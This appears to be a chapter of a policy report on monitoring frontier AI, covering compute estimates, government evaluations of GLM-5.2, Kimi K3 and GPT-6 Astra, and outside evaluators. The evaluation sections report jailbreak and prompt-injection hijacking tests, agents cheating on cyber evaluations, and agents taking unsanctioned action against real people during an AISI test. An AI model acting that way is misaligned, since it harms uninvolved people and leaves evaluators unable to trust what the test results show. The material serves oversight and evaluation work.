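The database also omits many sites. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Even if coverage were 79% and the world total were the lower figure from May, the missing sites would hold about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 40 of the large training runs described above. Most of the sites covered are in the United States. Other governments publish fewer permits, and Chinese developers often put substations inside buildings, so the method is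 weakest in countries whose companies are least likely to cooperate with a Western government.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies its own satellite-based model of data centres. A unit with a budget could buy it as a second opinion, but outsiders can't inspect the model, whereas Epoch AI publishes its method.

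### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Epoch AI takes the number from the developer's publications where it can, and otherwise estimates it in one of two ways. If analysts know the model's size and how much text it learned from, they can use:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

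If analysts know about the hardware instead, they can use:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another and sometimes break down.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. On 16-bit numbers, an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 operations. Outsiders seldom know the utilisation, or whether the company used faster 8-bit arithmetic, and both make a large difference:

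| Utilisation | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, even though the number of chips and the time are the same.

DeepSeek published enough about V3, the model behind R1, for anyone to try both formulas. V3 used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations, so the two formulas agree if utilisation was 33%. That figure is believable, which is some evidence that DeepSeek was telling the truth.

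The leading American developers publish much less. Epoch AI therefore labels its estimates of training compute "Confident" if it thinks they are accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. If a "Likely" estimate is 10^26 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27.

### Does compute still predict danger?

Governments like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a threshold of 10^26.

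This only works if models below the threshold are relatively weak, and that no longer seems to be true. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this includes the reinforcement learning after the main training. They consider it very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller unmonitored clusters may soon be enough, or may be already. Another user replied that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. That's a fair point, but a regulator would presumably also want to know about the other models.

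Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. In an earlier case, Willison (2025) posted a correction on his blog in which a writer reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Errors in the same direction are worse than random ones because they don't cancel out when analysts average several estimates.

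One likely cause is that outsiders can see a company's total computing power more easily than they can see how the company divides it. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of over a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. The company's data centres would look the same from above whether it was training a few enormous models or many small ones.

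The other reason a fixed threshold fails is that better algorithms get more out of each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how much more. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability improves with additional compute, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained all the models in a generation the same way. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute required for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

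If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26/6^*t* after *t* years, or 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. About 15 months after a threshold is set, a developer could reach the same capability with a tenth of the threshold's compute. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Three years later the same capability would cost about $650,000, even if the rental price had not fallen. A government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would soon cover university projects.

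The figure of six is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50. The two older generations of Llama in their data imply gains of four- or fivefold a year, while the newest implies twentyfold, which they find suspicious but can't explain. The threshold would fall tenfold in 20 months at the fourfold rate and in about nine months at the twentyfold rate. Their benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed to give useful help with a biological weapon could be falling at a different rate. The pace may also have changed since they wrote, because METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a recent acceleration.

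A unit could use benchmark scores to look for a sudden improvement in algorithms, which chip counts would not reveal. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, their method reliably detected it within two to three months under realistic conditions. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so a unit would need other evidence before alerting a minister.

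Compute still matters a great deal for finding the better algorithms in the first place, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, a company that quadruples its research compute while its labour stays the same makes progress almost twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that once we allow for growth in research compute, AI's contribution accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, rather than the 80% that METR estimated. The model's exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company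 spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

A threat-monitoring unit should pay more attention to a company's total computing power than to estimates for individual models, because the total is a reasonable guide to who will make the next advance. Finding out whether a particular model is dangerous requires testing, and a low compute estimate is a poor reason to skip the test. High estimates won't narrow the search for long either, since Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2030.

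### Prices, usage and job advertisements

Prices help show who else could build or use such models. The example run of 100,000 chips for 90 days takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour. Governments and large companies can afford that, but very few criminals can. The price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI.

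The price of using a finished model matters more for misuse. Stewart summarises an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. If the price of a given level of hacking skill fell tenfold in a year, an attack that requires $100,000 of model use this year would cost $10,000 next year. Price lists are easy to collect, but a company may sell below cost to win customers, so a sudden price cut doesn't prove that its model has become more efficient.

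Usage data show which models people have adopted. Willison (2026) describes an index that Ramp, a business credit card issuer, bases on the bills of 70,000 customers. In July 2026, 28% of these customers' spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8 and only 8% to the more expensive Fable 5. A unit could use such figures to judge how many businesses would be exposed to a flaw in a particular model. The figures are much less useful for tracking misuse, because terrorist groups are unlikely to pay with corporate cards.

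Download counts are even harder to interpret, because an automated system may fetch the same open-weight model thousands of times and one person can share a single download with thousands of others. Officials can at least conclude from a high count that it is too late to recall the model.

Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans before any construction is visible in satellite images. If a company advertises for engineers to run a large cluster in a town where it has no data centre, it probably intends to open one there. But companies leave advertisements up after filling the job, and they can describe secret work in vague terms. An advertisement is therefore a good reason to buy a satellite image of the town, but not to issue a warning.

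### Company accounts and other people's figures

A company's accounts can reveal facts about other companies. Nvidia said in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud services. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI concluded that Nvidia very likely meant OpenAI.

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power in two ways. The first uses OpenAI's disclosure that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which works out at 1.74 million H100-equivalents given the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. The second uses OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the hourly price of chips, and gives 1.64 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it would be more so if an outsider had measured either the power or the bill, because both figures probably come from OpenAI. For the end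 of 2024, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, a much wider gap.

Epoch AI's datasets also depend on each other. Its data-centre analysts often infer the type of chip in a building from Epoch's estimates of which companies own which chips, and they calculate their 46% coverage using its estimate of total chip sales. If the sales estimate is wrong, several charts will be wrong too, and a unit that counted them as separate evidence would be overconfident.

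Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing to be ahead. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a larger gap, but Anthropic may have rented cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year.

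Satellite images provide a check that doesn't rely on either company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held about 200,000 more. Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips, so a total of more than a million is plausible.

Two figures for the same company can both be correct but count different things. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have recorded sales through partners differently. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats Amazon's share as an expense. Before 2026, if a customer paid Microsoft $100 to use an OpenAI model, OpenAI recorded only $20. A hypothetical developer with $45 billion a year in direct sales and another $25 billion in sales through partners would have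 revenue of $70 billion by Anthropic's method but $50 billion by OpenAI's old one.

If an analyst assumes that the developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, using $70 billion instead of $50 billion raises the estimate of its computing power by 40%. The $70 billion figure is still better for judging how widely people use the developer's models and for comparing the developer with Anthropic, but the $50 billion figure is better for estimating how much the developer can afford to spend on research.

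## How governments test models that anyone can obtain

Commercial data can show who is able to build a powerful model, but somebody has to run the model to find out what it can do. Officials can run an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI, the US government's civilian testing centre, has described one such test, of GLM-5.2, in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The Beijing company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI seems to have published it at least a month after the model's release.

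### Installing the model

CAISI downloaded the parameters from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled, sending nothing to Z.ai's service. This keeps private test questions away from the developer, who could otherwise train the next model on them. It also prevents the model from changing during the test, as a hosted one might.

Testers who have the right file can still get the wrong score if they run the model at the wrong precision or with the wrong settings. Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs on less hardware, which can make the model slightly worse. Z.ai seems to serve customers a version rounded to 8 bits per number, so CAISI tested that version instead of the 16-bit one. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommendations for settings such as how much the model may write and how random its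 answers are.

To catch mistakes in the set-up, the testers repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published its own scores, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics. Much lower scores would most likely have meant a faulty installation, but they reproduced both. Small details of the set-up can affect results. On the mathematics tests in CAISI's own suite, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer, so a tester who had never seen the prompt would have underestimated the model. Matching two exam scores is still weak evidence that the model was working properly on tasks where it has to use a computer, and Z.ai had published no cyber scores to compare.

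### Tools, budgets and the American comparison

To test whether a model can hack or write software, evaluators need an agent scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and shows it the results. CAISI used a simple scaffold from Inspect, a free testing framework built by AISI, its British counterpart. One of the benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 security puzzles, most of which require the model to find a hidden piece of text. Another, ExploitBench, starts from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and uses 16 milestones to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. In a third, PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the model rewrites a program in another programming language.

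An agent can go on trying indefinitely, so the testers set a budget. On the puzzles and on PortBench it was a million weighted tokens per task, where:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input has a small weight because an agent rereads most of its earlier work at every step, and rereading takes little compute. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads a million different ones, but rereads them so often that its total input is 20 million. It has used 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens and can continue for a while. On ExploitBench, the limit was 300 messages per task.

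Until recently, limits like these made little difference because, as AISI explains, many models got stuck early and used up any extra budget without solving more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the limit now changes how difficult a task an agent can solve, and even how fast AI seems to be improving. GLM-5.2's scores therefore describe what it can do on CAISI's budget, and a well-funded attacker could spend more.

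The scores mean little without a comparison, so CAISI ran the same tests on American models through their developers' services. The separate filters that these companies use to detect and block dangerous requests were switched off so that the tests would measure the models' ability. Every model, including the Chinese model GLM-5.2, kept the refusals its developer had trained into it, although anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove them. Ordinary customers can't switch off the American companies' filters, so a university could repeat CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 but not the whole comparison.

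These are some of the results, as percentages. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
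| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached fewer than half as many milestones as Mythos Preview, although it appears to have caught up if you look only at the last two rows. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below Opus 4.8 and, according to CAISI, significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai could not have trained on PortBench's tasks, and preventing such training is a good reason for a government to write some of its own tasks.

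### Testing the safeguards

For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the American companies' filters back on because it wanted to know what the public would get. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, since people who run the model themselves wouldn't have any.

The testers first made 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyber attacks. They made each request without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and then with one. For each model, they used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given, which involved the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose. Attackers who don't reveal their purpose would apparently have little trouble with its safeguards.

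GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer would count against a model as much as a dangerous one. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which suggests that counting refusals alone would exaggerate how much a jailbreak helps an attacker.

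Another test covers attacks on the user, in which a criminal hides instructions in an email or a calendar entry, hoping that an AI agent will read and follow them. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. Software that repeatedly generated new attacks needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed American models.

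For an open-weight model, safeguard results matter less than capability scores. CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who downloads the model can also modify it to stop refusing harmful requests. A threat-monitoring unit should therefore assume that a determined attacker can use all of the model's capabilities.

### One scale for many tests

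A minister won't want nine scores per model. CAISI combines them using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has a one-half chance of success. In general, the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). Adding a fixed amount to a model's ability therefore multiplies its odds on every task by the same factor. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings.

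If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds of success are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A model 400 points stronger has ten times those odds, or 2.5, so it solves the task 2.5/3.5 of the time, which is about 71%. Another 400 points would raise that to 96%.

Nobody knows the models' abilities or the tasks' difficulties beforehand, so a computer looks for the values that best fit all the observed results. For GLM-5.2, those results covered 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Not every model has to take every test, because performance on some tasks helps predict performance on others. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

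CAISI has published the numbers behind an earlier chart. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) scored the model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each give or take about 28 points. A 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93% of the time if DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving it.

The method treats ability as a single quantity, but the results in the table fit that assumption badly. GPT-5.5 is 22 percentage points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the security puzzles but less than three points ahead on ExploitBench. A single score for "cyber ability" has to average the two gaps, so a unit worried about a particular kind of attack should look at the benchmark closest to that attack before the combined score.

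Testers learn very little about a model's ability from easy tests. The information from one attempt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This value is 0.25 when a model has an even chance and about 0.02 when it succeeds 98% of the time, so a tester would need about 13 attempts at the easier task to learn as much as from one attempt at the harder task. Every model in the table scored at least 97% on the mathematics test, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

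The choice of tests also affects the ranking. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The GLM-5.2 analysis covered four subjects and left out abstract reasoning, so points in the two reports are not quite comparable. There may have been a good reason for the omission, but dropping a test on which one Chinese model had done badly could make GLM-5.2 look slightly closer to the American models.

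### Kimi K3, tested in a week

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a few days before the parameters were due. Testing the model this quickly meant testing it less thoroughly. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selection of cyber evaluations, and they had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

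The most severe outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. The agencies also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 averaged step 11.

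From that one success, the agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access to the network and told it to attack. They didn't claim more because The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route through the network.

Neither zero out of 41 nor one out of ten gives a very precise estimate of the true rate. If a model's true chance of success on each task is *p*, it fails all 41 with probability (1 − *p*)^41. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so zero successes are compatible with any true rate up to about 7%. (A stricter convention, which splits the 5% between errors in both directions, gives 8.6%.) A model that succeeds 20 times in 41 on average would have about one chance in a trillion of failing every time, so the agencies can be confident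 that Kimi K3 was far behind the leaders, but not that it would fail on all of the next 41 flaws. All the tasks come from one piece of software, so even the 7% applies only to similar flaws.

One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. That range matters to anyone planning a defence, because a criminal who makes ten independent attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt has a 1% chance, but is almost certain to succeed if each has a 45% chance. Small samples also make rankings unreliable. GPT-5.5 completed the same network in three of ten attempts in AISI's tests. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded four times in total, their successes would split 3–1 or 4–0 more than half the time.

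More attempts would help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run on this network at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. Measuring a success rate of 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 runs, or roughly $12,000 at the higher price. AISI can easily afford that, so time is more likely to be the constraint, especially when officials want to publish within a week.

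### Two scores for the same model

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later, and neither document explains the difference.

The difference could be due to chance. CAISI gives its figure a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of 0.9 percentage points. If the 24% figure has a similar standard error, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 2.6 points or more only about 4% of the time.

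But the published standard error of 0.9 points is probably too small. For a simple pass rate, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of independent results. This formula gives the 2.9 points that CAISI reports for GLM-5.2 on the 285 security puzzles. For ExploitBench, a standard error of 0.9 points would require about 2,000 independent results. The benchmark has 41 tasks with 16 milestones each, or 656 milestones in total, so running every task three times would produce 1,968 results. CAISI doesn't describe its calculation, but if it counted milestones this way, it treated them as independent when they aren't. A model that gets stuck early on a flaw will usually miss all the later milestones for that flaw. If a model instead reached either every milestone on a task or none, and ran each task once, there would be only 41 independent results and the standard error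 would be 6.4 points. The right figure is somewhere between 0.9 and 6.4 points, so luck is a more plausible explanation than the published error suggests.

The agencies may also have changed something between the two reports, such as the number of runs or the software. CAISI had rewritten ExploitBench to work with Inspect, and agent tests are easy to break. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that agent tests depend on many pieces of software and that a pass rate doesn't show how a model got its result. A model can fail because a tool crashed, or pass by cheating. AISI said in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To find out what happened, evaluators have to read the record of what the model did, which takes much longer than reading a score.

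GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in July's first report and 24% in the second. The 24% is the better figure to compare with Kimi K3's 32%, because the agencies published those two together, though GLM-5.2 is behind on either figure. Someone tracking GLM-5.2's scores across the two reports could mistake a change in the test for progress.

### AISI's longer record

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, avoids some of this by pooling two years of tests on more than 30 models, usually with ten attempts at each task. The best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and at half two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which usually require a person to have more than ten years' experience.

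Outside cyber security, AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a laboratory procedure with viruses as non-experts with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean 54% of the group with a model. Models' success rate on simplified versions of the tasks they would need to copy themselves to other computers rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. In every system it tested, AISI also found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later.

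The most useful measure for a threat-monitoring unit is the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, in hours of a human expert's time. Narayan, the AI minister, cited this measure to Parliament. In the trends report, the length was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how two new models then exceeded that trend.

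AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. But by May 2026, only eight months after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its day, which exaggerates the jump somewhat but doesn't fully explain it.

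AISI describes weaknesses in its estimate. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit the newest models succeeded too often for their task length to be calculated. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't measure anything beyond that. But the earlier doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, and software results from METR, the independent evaluator, imply 4.2 months.

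AISI also tested GLM-5.2, giving it five attempts at each of 70 private tasks, and found it comparable to Opus 4.6. CAISI had reached the same result with different tasks. This agreement is better evidence for the result than either agency's error bars, because a mistake in one set of tasks is unlikely to appear in the other. GLM-5.2 did less well on the simulated networks, where it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

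### Testing becomes dangerous, and Zero Energy falls

Testing a hacking agent is itself risky. AISI used to give agents open internet access and switch off the developers' misuse filters, since a real attacker would have the internet and might get past the filters. In July 2026 it ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm, but the institute now requires testers to justify internet access and is building monitors that can block an agent during a test. Tighter controls make a test less realistic, so future scores may be a little lower for reasons unrelated to the models.

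AISI also built a series of harder test networks after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may do worse.

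According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 times out of 11:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

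The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same reasoning as for Kimi K3's 41 failures. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that didn't finish, which could make its success rate look too high if those runs were going badly. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration, which can make a network easier or harder than its builders intended. A larger uncertainty is how well the results apply to other networks, since all 23 successes were on the same one. AISI would learn more about other companies' defences from one run on each of 12 networks than from 12 runs on one network, but at five months per network that is hard to arrange.

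Zero Energy also gave poor early warning, because results went from no successes to all successes in one generation of models, with no intermediate scores. Counting completed steps, as AISI does for The Last Ones, might have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was getting closer to success.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it around 18 November. The public learned of the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urging all organisations to reconsider their risks. Officials probably acted on the result privately before that, but a company with no government contacts would have learned of the danger only after the model was on sale.

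### Can a government evaluator be independent?

Ministers can want a particular result from a government's tests. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models. In the announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, and its duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI, so readers had reason to wonder whether it could have announced the opposite result.

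The findings that CAISI published beside those remarks were more specific, and some were open to technical objections. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. It also reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as American frontier models. It gave no rates in the announcement, so this could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, which are very different problems. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Governments can fairly measure this, but it has little to do with whether a model can help somebody break into a network, and CAISI blurred the difference by putting both in one list of "shortcomings and risks".

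The jailbreak results are harder to dismiss. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Bad luck or favourable wording can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. The political language is a reason to check the measurements, but it isn't evidence that they were wrong.

CAISI's later reports are drier. In December 2025 CAISI still scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and found about 26% agreement in Chinese and 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no such test. In it, CAISI also lists its settings, token budgets and standard errors, and acknowledges that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

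More convincingly, the centre has published results that don't fit Lutnick's account. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It chose GPT-5.4 mini as the reference among American models because all the others were significantly weaker or significantly more expensive per token. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which removes the easiest way to favour one side. It reported that GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, less than a year after hijacking had been one of the main complaints about DeepSeek.

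The administration's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and all the assessments of individual models that NIST has listed since the centre was re-established in June 2025 appear to be of Chinese ones. They include American models for comparison. One of these, Mythos Preview, has the highest ExploitBench score in the GLM-5.2 assessment, but a reader who wanted to know how dangerous it was would find only a few rows of results in a report about another model.

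AISI has a different problem, because it needs companies' permission to test their models before launch and without filters. It wrote in the trends report that it didn't intend to compare specific models or developers, and it left the names off its safeguard results, so customers couldn't tell whose safeguards an expert had broken in ten minutes. AISI has been more open in 2026. Its reports now name the models, and in July it published an account of its own failed precautions.

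Open-weight models offer the best protection against both kinds of pressure because outsiders can repeat the test. A university could probably establish whether 21.4% or 24% is closer to GLM-5.2's true score by running ExploitBench on it several times and publishing every run.

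## Evaluators outside government

A university that reran ExploitBench would be a third-party evaluator, a testing organisation that is neither the model's developer nor part of a government. A threat-monitoring unit can check its own results against those of such evaluators. A few evaluators have also seen internal AI company data that most officials will never see.

### Who they are and what they measure

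The best-known evaluator outside government is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It mainly measures how much work a model can do without supervision, because a model that can't stay on task for more than ten minutes is unlikely to escape human control.

Epoch AI writes benchmarks and, much like CAISI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. Epoch AI found that the best score on this index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

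SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, specialises in biological threats. In April 2025, it and several partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

University groups tend to take on narrower questions. In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 15 known software flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given their published descriptions, and 7% without them. The lesson for governments was that announcing a flaw before people had installed the fix had become more dangerous.

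Concordia AI tests Chinese and Western models for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, and follows what Chinese developers publish about safety. Its work is useful to a Western unit with few Chinese speakers, but because it is based in Beijing, it may not be free to publish everything it finds.

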